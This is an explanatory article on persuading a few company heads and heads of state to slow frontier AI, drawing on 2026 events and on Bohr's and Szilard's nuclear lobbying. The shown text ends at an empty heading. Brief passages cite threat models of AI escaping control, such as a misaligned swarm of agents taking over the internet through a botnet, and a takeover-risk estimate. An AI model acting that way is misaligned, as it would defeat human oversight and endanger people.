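# Targeted persuasion of a few powerful people as an AI safety strategy

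## What targeted persuasion is and who controls frontier AI

Targeted persuasion is a direct, mostly private effort to change the beliefs or decisions of a few specific people who have unusual power over an outcome. Physicists and biologists used it earlier, when they took their arguments about nuclear and biological weapons directly to presidents, with mixed results. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and also the companies that train them. People who worry about AI have adopted targeted persuasion because a small number of company heads and heads of state largely decide how fast and how carefully those systems are developed.

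An advocate picks a decision, such as whether to release a new model, finds out who makes it, and tries to persuade that person in a meeting or a memo written only for them. A decision-maker here is someone whose own choice can change what a company or state does. Gatekeepers are the aides, advisers and military officers who control what reaches a decision-maker, and an advocate often has to persuade them first. Advocates for any cause can use this method. An investor who wants faster development, for example, can meet with the same decision-maker. Such opposing efforts are called counter-lobbying.

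### Where the boundary runs

Briefing many legislators also involves meeting people in office, but unlike targeted persuasion, it relies on reaching a large number of them. The British campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 140 UK lawmakers on catastrophic risks from AI. Hardly any of them could change policy alone, and leaving one unimpressed does the campaign little harm because hundreds of others remain. An advocate trying to persuade the head of a government may have only three or four people to talk to, and those people talk to one another.

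Public advocacy means trying to change the views or behaviour of large numbers of people so that leaders respond to them. One example is Team Human, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Open letters are harder to classify. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed only to the US government. They published it with their names, and its influence comes from how many people signed and where they work. It therefore belongs with public advocacy, even though an advocate could also bring a copy to a private meeting.

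Taking a job inside a company or government also differs from targeted persuasion. An employee who designs a safety test, or an official who drafts an order, changes the outcome through the authority of the job and accepts the employer's rules in exchange. The distinction is less clear when an employee privately raises a concern with the chief executive. That conversation is targeted persuasion if the argument is what influences the executive, even though the job gave the employee access.

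### What advocates fear, and why slowing down is hard

Advocates fear two broad kinds of harm. People could misuse a capable system, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or the people who run a system could lose control of it. Both worries have grown as AI has taken over more of the work of building AI. If models do the research that produces better models, each generation can shorten the wait for the next, while testing a system and understanding its behaviour may not speed up as much. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of a real risk that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

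Fear of this kind does not by itself slow anyone down. If one company slows alone, its rivals catch up, its customers and investors may move to them, and the frontier advances at almost the same speed. Every company head could therefore prefer a general slowdown and still decline to go first. The employees who signed the July letter described the same pressure on countries as on companies. The money at stake adds to the pressure. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure by 2032, and an analysis that found the largest cloud companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than it had brought in. One way around the problem is a conditional commitment, a promise to act if specified others act too.

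Competition can push AI companies towards responsible practices as well as speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company known for a responsible practice attracts recruits, and that its rivals then copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. His evidence is Anthropic's own hiring experience, and he concedes that a leading company that sets a good example also speeds up the field.

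Even people who want to slow down disagree about how large the risk is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The main question is how long it will take to learn to make a superintelligent system safe. American companies might manage it within their lead over China if it takes only a year or two, but if it takes much longer, domestic measures won't be enough and the two countries will have to reach an agreement. Other experts think the danger is remote, including Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Yet Anthropic itself warned prospective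 investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The company heads

The nearest thing to an official list of the American decision-makers dates from September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the six:

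- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

An advocate would need to correct the list before using it. Sam Altman, not Brockman, is chief executive of OpenAI. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's models. Huang's power comes mainly from the chips Nvidia sells to nearly everyone else. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event without signing (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both supply frontier companies with money and computing power.

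A company head can do a good deal without outside agreement. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in an essay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told an interviewer the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber et al.). He also said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. Outsiders rarely learn how much of such a decision the chief executive made personally; Amodei, for example, wrote "we" throughout his essay.

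Boards and shareholders limit chief executives' power to different degrees at different companies. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other investors cannot remove him. Pichai has no such protection, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return.

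Anthropic's arrangements are unusually well documented. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the board in early October: two seats for Amodei and his sister Daniela, one for a director chosen by investors, and four for directors elected by the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. One of the trust's seats was vacant, and Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties. With the support of his sister and the investors' director, he could therefore win a vote against all three of the trust's directors. He would have lost if the trust had filled its fourth seat and all four of its directors had voted against him. Later that month the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock-market listing. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the structure proposed in the filing, the seven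 co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust still elects most of the board. Persuading Amodei alone would be enough for a delay of some weeks. For a step that threatened the company's survival, he would probably also need the support of the trust's directors.

Rivals limit a company head more than the board does. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

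The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded and financed through his hedge fund; Moonshot AI, founded by Yang Zhilin; Z.ai, which makes the GLM models; and the technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance. Their heads can also delay a model or decline to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it, but they answer to the state more directly than American heads do. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. American export controls also restrict which chips these companies can buy. Outsiders know much less about how these companies make decisions, and American or European advocates have far fewer ways to reach their leaders.

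### The two heads of state

Donald Trump can change American AI policy by signing an order or declining to sign one. He cancelled his predecessor's AI policies on returning to office, and in 2025 he signed an order against the states' varying AI laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) counts his executive order of June 2, 2026 and security memorandum of June 6 as signs of a more cautious stance. The executive order lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would reduce America's advantage.

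The June order also shows the limits of what the president can do alone, since companies take part voluntarily. An executive order instructs federal agencies, but to bind private companies a president needs a law, either a new one from Congress or an existing one such as the export-control statutes. Courts can strike down an order that exceeds the president's authority, and the next president can cancel it. Laws passed by Congress are more durable but take longer to make. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions facing AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

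Xi Jinping faces no opposition legislature and no election that could replace him, and the Chinese state can order a company to withdraw a product. He still depends on ministries, provinces and companies to carry out his decisions, and many of them want growth. Neither Xi nor Trump can give orders to the other's companies, though Trump can hold Chinese developers back through export controls on chips. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump said afterwards he had not wanted to do more "because we're leading". Trump could reach a wider agreement with Xi on his own authority, but a successor could drop it. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

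### What an advocate can ask for

"Slow down" covers requests of very different sizes, and the number of people who must agree grows with the size.

| Request | Who can grant it | Closest precedent by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test before release | One company head | Voluntary US vetting of up to a month |
| Outside evaluators with an employee's access | One company head | Anthropic has begun this |
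| Holding back a finished model | One company head | OpenAI's halted rollout in September |
| Delaying a training run | One company head, if the board does not object | Anthropic's six weeks |
| A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | One company head for a short wait, Congress for an industry-wide rule | Anthropic's 14-day experiment; Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days by law |
| A cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research | Congress, or all the leading companies together | A proposal that Lifland supports |
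| A pause in AI research and development | A national government, or all its leading companies together | A proposal that Lifland supports |
| A US–China treaty to slow development | Both heads of state and the US Senate | The incident channel |

The apparent size of a concession is a poor guide to its effect. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thought this slightly too low. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would gain about two months. These are medians of wide distributions and depend on the model's assumptions.

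The size of the request matters just as much when judging whether persuasion works. An experiment in which an official reads a memo and revises an estimate is evidence mostly about the small requests at the top of the table, while arms-control agreements between hostile states are evidence about the large requests at the bottom. A chief executive's agreement to wait two weeks is little evidence of whether a president would sign a treaty.

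Anyone weighing this strategy has to answer several questions, roughly in this order. Does it make sense to concentrate on a few people? Whom should an advocate approach, and how can a stranger get a hearing? Have studies found that evidence and argument change officials' minds? When does warning a leader about a technology lead them to build it faster? Will the head of a company slow down if rivals don't, and can anyone hold a president's attention when others are arguing the opposite? What makes a promise outlast the person who made it? How does private access affect advocates' credibility? How much effort should go to persuading the public instead, and how could anyone tell afterwards whether a private conversation made the difference? Finally, how much of the strategy does the evidence support?

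## Deciding whether to concentrate on a few people

An advocate with one year and a small budget could spend both on persuading a handful of leaders, or instead on briefing legislators, building a public movement or paying for safety research. Concentrating on the leaders makes sense only if the likely gain is larger than that from the alternatives. The advocate also has to allow for harm, because a warning about a powerful technology can make a leader want it sooner.

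### The case for starting with the decision-maker

Supporters of targeted persuasion start with the decision they want and then identify the person who makes it. Some compare this to selling software to hospitals, where telephoning the person who chooses the software at each chain works better than advertising in medical magazines. In AI, the decisions include how large a model to train, whether to use a new model internally before releasing it, and whether to contact a rival when a dangerous system seems close. Supporters suspect that an advocate who cannot name both the person and the decision has no real plan.

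Supporters of concentrating on a few people argue that making a few hundred engineers slightly more worried about AI may do some good, but the same weeks of work might have reached the one executive who could delay a release. A targeted attempt also produces a clear result, because the executive either grants the request or refuses it. The advocate can then adjust the next attempt, whereas someone who gives public talks may never find out whether they changed anything. Supporters also warn against relying on job titles, since a few senior employees sometimes make a decision that formally belongs to the chief executive.

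Some people with the same goal would rather talk to employees in general, because outsiders cannot foresee which decision will matter or hear about it in time. They imagine an engineer who sees a model's abilities jump sharply during training, stops the run and takes the results to the company's leaders, who then agree with a rival to stop together. Only an engineer who already understood the danger would do that. Supporters of the targeted approach reply that it is very hard to improve the judgement of a whole organisation once it has more than about ten people, and the frontier companies are far larger.

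The case for persuading a few powerful people is stronger when time is short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Few public movements have changed a national policy that quickly. In a call that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, some legislators asked the AI companies to negotiate a slower pace among themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

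In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked why agreement should be so hard when Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She thought that if the four agreed on a mutual pause, they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to enforce it. China's leader would also have to agree, and Grace wondered whether any of them had his phone number.

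The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a failed 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, has taken this reasoning furthest in practice. Its president argues in *Persuading Trump of a proper US China led AI treaty* (Guerreschi, 2026) that no AI treaty will matter unless the United States and China both sign it. Xi has already called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi thinks the open question is whether Trump will join him. The coalition therefore tries to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Musk and Altman, and has written a memo of more than 350 pages profiling them.

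### The case against

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied physicists such as Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr, who had prestige, expertise and access to powerful people but still failed to change how the United States used the atomic bomb or whether it shared control of it. They draw the most discouraging conclusion from this history, which is that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably must be the decision-maker.

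Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes a counterexample from the same period. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, the head of a research institute in Washington, wanted a new wartime research agency that would report directly to the president. He first won support in the military, in Congress and from Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide. Hopkins prepared the president, who then approved Bush's proposal in less than ten minutes. The article attributes Bush's success to his place in the establishment, his organised colleagues and his willingness to leave policy to generals and politicians.

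Bush was not the decision-maker, so the strict version of the thesis is wrong. A weaker version still holds, which is that prestige and a good argument achieve little without allies and an understanding of the institution. Bush's success is only modest encouragement for AI safety advocates, because he asked for better weapons from a president who expected war. Szilard and Bohr asked for restraint, and a request to slow AI down is more like theirs.

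Becoming a decision-maker does not remove competitive pressure either. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and started their own company. Dario Amodei, its CEO, no longer needs anyone's permission to be heard, but he still considers his competitors when deciding how far to slow down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to seeking agreement from company heads at all. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a plan which fails when the head of an AI company says no "is no plan at all". If Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, they expect that the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if he succeeded, another company or country would build the dangerous system anyway. They also doubt that most of the executives are honest enough to make deals with. They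 want governments to halt the race to superintelligence everywhere and to give company heads no say in it.

This objection is strong against asking a company head for a shutdown, but weaker against asking for less. OpenAI halted a model's rollout in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, and both chief executives kept their jobs. The objection also does not rule out persuading heads of state, whose consent a global halt would need. Guerreschi's plan combines the two approaches. It aims for a treaty between governments, but he told one sceptical reader that the campaign first needed to win over only two influential people, naming Hassabis and Amodei.

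Other critics think that leaders follow the public. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement on AI safety, argues that large social changes happened when public opinion forced institutions to respond, and seldom because a few experts had quiet conversations. He expects market incentives and international competition to stop companies from slowing down voluntarily. He asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI, which took about three minutes on average, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. But he measured only what people reported immediately after reading, and he had no comparison group that read something else. Even if the concern lasts, the study doesn't show that politicians would act on it. His prediction about companies has also proved too strong, since there have been some voluntary delays, though they have been short.

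### What has to go right

All these arguments concern the size of a few quantities, and a simple formula combines them:

Expected value = P(access) × P(belief changes) × P(acts) × P(action lasts) × benefit − P(backfire) × harm

P stands for probability. Each of the first four probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so P(acts) is the chance that a leader who has been convinced then acts. Multiplying them gives the chance that all four steps succeed. Backfire covers any way the attempt makes matters worse.

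The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an advocate has a 0.2 chance of a serious hearing, a 0.3 chance of changing the leader's mind if heard, a 0.3 chance that the leader then acts, and a 0.5 chance that the action lasts. The chance of complete success is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%. If the attempt also has a 0.02 chance of causing an equally large harm, its expected harm is more than twice its expected benefit, and its net expected value is −0.011 times the benefit of success.

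None of the steps looks hopeless, but the product of their probabilities is tiny. Doubling any one of the four probabilities adds 0.009, which isn't enough to make this attempt worthwhile. Halving the chance of backfire adds slightly more, 0.010. If the advocate can't make backfire less likely, the chance of complete success has to more than double for the attempt to be worthwhile, for instance through an argument that changes the leader's mind with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3.

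Better access can make things worse. Backfires mostly happen after a leader has heard the advocate, so with a 0.2 chance of access, a 0.02 overall chance of backfire means a 0.1 chance in each hearing. The chance that a hearing leads to lasting action is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045. Raising access from 0.2 to certainty, with nothing else changed, would raise the expected loss from 0.011 to 0.055. In this example the advocate should go ahead only if fewer than about one hearing in 22 would backfire, so it is worth testing an argument on people who resemble the leader before seeking an introduction.

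Access is also easy to overestimate. Guerreschi's coalition planned 15 to 20 meetings for a tour of the United States in October 2025 and held more than 85, including 23 with policy officials at AI companies. He reports that these meetings opened direct routes to two of the campaign's ten main targets. The tour was impressive for an organisation that has run on $60,000 of outside funding, but having a route to someone is not the same as getting to make the case to them.

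The benefit of success and the harm of a backfire need not be equal, and changing their ratio can reverse the decision. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay on AI policy, cites a tentative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% in conditions roughly like today's and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that slows development. A 0.009 chance of achieving that 38-point reduction lowers the expected risk by about 0.34 of a percentage point. If a backfire would raise the risk by ten points, a 0.02 chance of one raises the expected risk by 0.2 of a point, so the attempt is worth making.

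Supporters often have something like this in mind when they say that the companies are already racing, so a clumsy conversation can't make things much worse. But 0.009 was a figure for persuading one person, and an international agreement requires persuading at least two heads of state and their officials. If the chance of getting the agreement were a tenth as large, the same attempt would again be expected to do more harm than good. A small request is more likely to succeed but brings less benefit, so even a modest risk of backfire can outweigh it.

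### How many people have to agree

The number of people who must agree changes the odds more than anything else in the formula. Suppose an advocate can persuade each of seven company heads with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 92%. The chance that all seven agree is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600.

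If the example of two particular leaders agreeing would raise the chance of agreement to 0.9 for each of the other five, the chance that all seven agree is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or about 5%. The first two agreements are the main obstacle, because the advocate has only a 9% chance of getting both. If any two of the seven could set the example, and the advocate could go back to everyone who had refused, the chance that all seven agree would rise to 43%. That assumes leaders who have refused are as open to the example as those nobody has asked.

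| What the advocate needs | Assumed chance for each leader | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of seven agrees | 0.3 | 92% |
| All seven agree | 0.3 | 0.02% |
| All seven agree, after two particular leaders go first | 0.3 for those two, then 0.9 | 5% |
| All seven agree, after any two go first and the rest hear a second request | 0.3, then 0.9 | 43% |
| All seven make a conditional promise | 0.7 | 8% |
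| At least five of seven make a conditional promise | 0.7 | 65% |

The figure of 0.3 is generous. In the earlier example, the chance of gaining access, changing a belief and prompting action was 0.018. At that figure for each leader, the chance that at least one of the seven acts falls from 92% to 12%. If each approach also has a 0.02 chance of backfiring, the chance that at least one of the seven backfires is 13%.

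The other doubtful assumption is that company heads decide independently. They read the same news and watch one another. If their answers always matched, the chance that at least one agreed and the chance that all agreed would both be 30%. Something closer to this happened on September 12, 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They may have been following Amodei's essay or reacting to the same alarming events, and in either case multiplying separate probabilities is misleading. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than slowing down. Within days, Huamani (2026) found in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the industry was divided and that some executives resented the suggestion that they needed outside help to keep their systems safe. Grace's four company heads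 had not agreed on a mutual pause by early December.

**Unilateral requests** ask one leader to act whatever the others do. They suit targeted persuasion best, because an advocate can succeed even if every other leader refuses. One company's action may achieve little, as Lifland estimated for Anthropic's six-week delay, but some unilateral steps are useful whatever competitors do, and competitors may copy them. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Huamani reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment.

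**Joint requests** need everyone, or nearly everyone, to agree. If each of the seven companies has a 0.3 chance of agreeing, an agreement among all of them would have to be worth about 4,200 times as much as a single company's action to justify the same effort. If two particular leaders go first and each of the others then has a 0.9 chance of following, it needs to be worth only about 17 times as much. Advocates of a joint slowdown should therefore spend most of their effort on the leaders most likely to go first and on making their example visible. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, which adds at least one more decision-maker. The New York call asked for an agreement that outsiders could verify, and each company would have to accept that condition too.

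**Conditional commitments** address the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both held back. A leader who promises to slow down only if the others do risks little. If that raises each leader's chance of promising from 30% to 70%, the chance that all seven promise is still only 8%. Letting the promises take effect once five leaders have made them raises the chance of a slowdown to 65%, but leaves up to two companies free to race ahead. The five would accept that only if the other two were well behind or a government restrained them.

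Leaders may not find a conditional promise easier to make. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a conditional pause obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. He prefers a limited unilateral pause, in which one company stops training on its own terms, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. In the terms of the table, Irving is trying to reduce what a company loses by going first.

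Irving was replying to the essayist Scott Alexander, who had criticised the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause but objects to people who campaign mainly or only for unilateral stops. Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander, partly because he thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, whether or not others follow. An advocate can put that argument to a single leader even when rivals seem unlikely to stop.

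The conditions that make a request acceptable to a company head may also make it useless for building public support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that a demand for chief executives to pause if everyone else does "can only rally so many people".

### Which assumptions are in dispute

Supporters and critics disagree about how much persuading remains to be done. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, accepts that private meetings once worked. Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates while he was Britain's prime minister led to the UK's AI safety institute and the first AI safety summit. But Leicht thinks the time for that approach has passed in the main AI jurisdictions, partly because leaders there already know about AI, so advocates can no longer be the first to explain it. *The current bottleneck is political will,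 not research* estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author met in international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem with AI. Both could be right, in which case a first briefing is worth most in the countries with the least control over frontier AI.

The same essay divides policymakers into four levels: aware of the problem, convinced of it, actively working on it, and willing to make sacrifices for it. Grace's four company heads are already convinced, at least in public. More arguments about the danger would add little, and the important question is whether they will act even if it hurts their companies. Some critics doubt they will, because they think the companies lack incentives to slow down and already have the information. Supporters answer that a leader can sometimes change the incentives, for instance by asking a government to bind every company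 at once.

The dispute over Trump is about his character as well as his incentives. Guerreschi believes that low approval ratings make the president want a historic deal. A commenter on his essay replied that past decisions are the best guide to future ones, so a poor record predicts more poor decisions. The commenter added that the coalition can't match what OpenAI can spend to influence policy. Another reader, who planned to donate, worried that people who care about the issue tend to be odd and poorly connected, and so are the wrong people to persuade the powerful.

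The two sides also compare the strategy with different alternatives. Those who expect dangerous systems within a year or two compare it with nobody in power acting in time, so they accept a low chance of success. Those who expect to have longer compare it with building a public movement, which might make every later meeting with powerful people more effective. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a Social Change Lab report that found most AI safety advocacy had been expert-driven and cut off from "broader public energy". If so, another private briefing may add less than a country's first public campaign.

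## Choosing whom to approach and getting a hearing

An advocate needs to identify the person who can grant the request, find a way to reach them and prepare something to give them. Scientists have done this over nuclear and biological weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met privately with both of the leaders who controlled the atomic bomb. In 1945 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the bomb project, and his colleagues in Chicago tried to get several papers to the president. In 1969 and 1970 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, wrote papers for a friend who advised Richard Nixon on national security. Only Meselson got what he asked for, though he never met the president.

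### Bohr's two meetings

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb. He expected an arms race once the Soviet Union had a bomb too. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, that the project existed, and to open talks on controlling the bomb before they used it. He made this case in a July 1944 memorandum for Roosevelt, quoted in *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024). Bohr wrote that only "a universal agreement in true confidence" could prevent the competition, and that countries would have to be open with one another about their industry and military preparations. He suggested that scientists who already knew each other across borders might make the first unofficial contact.

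Bohr was right to approach both Roosevelt and Churchill, because under the agreement they had made in Quebec in 1943, neither country could tell a third about the atomic bomb project without the other's consent. He could not reach either man by himself. His case went to Churchill through Sir John Anderson, the minister who oversaw Britain's atomic work, and to Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of the president.

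Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and opposed any approach to the Soviets from the start. Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt in August went very well. According to Burja and Lerangis, the president told Bohr that he had read the memorandum and agreed that the Soviets should be approached. He thought the prospects were good from what he knew of Stalin, and he expected Churchill to come round.

A few weeks later, on September 18 or 19 (the State Department's edition gives both dates), the two leaders initialled a short secret agreement at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In the text, which appears in the Nuclear Museum's *Churchill's Copy of the Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, they rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control, and noted that they might use it against Japan. They agreed that British and American collaboration should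 continue after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Bohr had suggested telling one allied government about the atomic bomb project in confidence, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world. They may have misunderstood him, or Churchill may have described the idea in its least attractive form, and Bohr was not there to correct the error.

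Nobody knows how far Roosevelt ever agreed with Bohr. Von Hippel writes that he was interested and that Churchill vetoed the idea, but Roosevelt may simply have been pleasant. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data describes him as a secretive man who tried to charm everyone and did not explain himself. When Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, once asked him whether the secretary of the navy should join discussions of the bomb, he gave a strange smile and answered "No, I guess not, not now." Either way, Bohr left the August meeting with only Roosevelt's opinion, because Roosevelt had not told any official to do anything.

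Bohr's memorandum may have made it easier to do nothing. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that he didn't specify the stages of control, the inspections, or what would happen to existing weapons and raw materials. A president who liked the idea would still have had to find somebody to turn it into a plan.

Bohr's route also drew suspicion. On September 23 Bush visited General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, to discuss Bohr's contacts with Frankfurter, and Groves could not tell him how the two had come to talk. According to Bush's note of the conversation, the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), both men saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. That helped Bohr little, since the two leaders had already ordered the enquiries. He had also gone around potential allies inside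 the American project. That same month, Bush and the chemist James Conant made a related argument in a memorandum for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warning that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

### The Chicago papers

In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In March 1945 he drafted another for Einstein, about controlling nuclear weapons after the war, but Roosevelt died in April without seeing it. Szilard then went to Truman's White House, where the staff sent him to James Byrnes, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Byrnes advised the new president on the bomb and would soon be his secretary of state.

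The referral was a serious one, since few people had more influence with Truman on this question than Byrnes. Szilard took along Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to add weight. Szilard wanted to warn Byrnes about an arms race some years away, but Byrnes had other concerns. Szilard later recalled that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Eastern Europe, and worried about what Congress would say if the government spent two billion dollars and had nothing to show for it. Szilard's manner may not have helped, since he could arouse annoyance and anger as well as admiration, according to a profile in Physics Today. He and Urey left frustrated.

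Byrnes did change his mind within the year. In December 1945, as secretary of state, he adopted a modified version of a plan by Bush for sharing atomic information and giving up American bombs in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the switch to his discovery that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. Once his own policy had run into trouble, he welcomed an argument he had rejected in May.

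Back in Chicago, Szilard joined a committee led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had allowed Franck to study the social and political implications of the bomb. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the resulting Franck Report, and seven people signed it in June 1945. The report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and it urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations first.

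Compton sent the report to Stimson, the head of the War Department, with a covering letter saying that it left out the lives a longer war would cost. It then went to the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb. Stimson chaired the committee, and Byrnes sat on it as Truman's representative. The committee asked Compton and three other scientists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, whether any demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender as effectively as bombing cities. They replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". There is no sign that Truman read the report.

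Von Hippel objects that the committee asked the wrong question. Franck's group was worried about what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, but the committee asked the four scientists only what would make Japan surrender, which excluded most of the report's argument. The episode also shows that advocates can't count on shared expertise to win agreement. The officials consulted scientists who disagreed with Szilard, and one of them, Oppenheimer, had already told Szilard in person in May that he disagreed.

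Szilard's last attempt was the *Szilard Petition* (1945), addressed to the president and dated July 17. Seventy other scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed it. According to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*, the number of signers across the whole project reached 155, and they wanted Truman to weigh the moral considerations and offer Japan specific terms of surrender. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves. Groves kept it until the beginning of August, when the first bomb was ready for use, then forwarded it to Stimson's office. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

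So everyone who handled the petition either thought the bomb should be used or had the job of delivering it. Groves afterwards looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had mentioned classified information to the British, which might have exposed Szilard to prosecution under the Espionage Act. Groves found nothing, but Szilard had little influence on American nuclear policy after that.

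### Whether anyone could have succeeded

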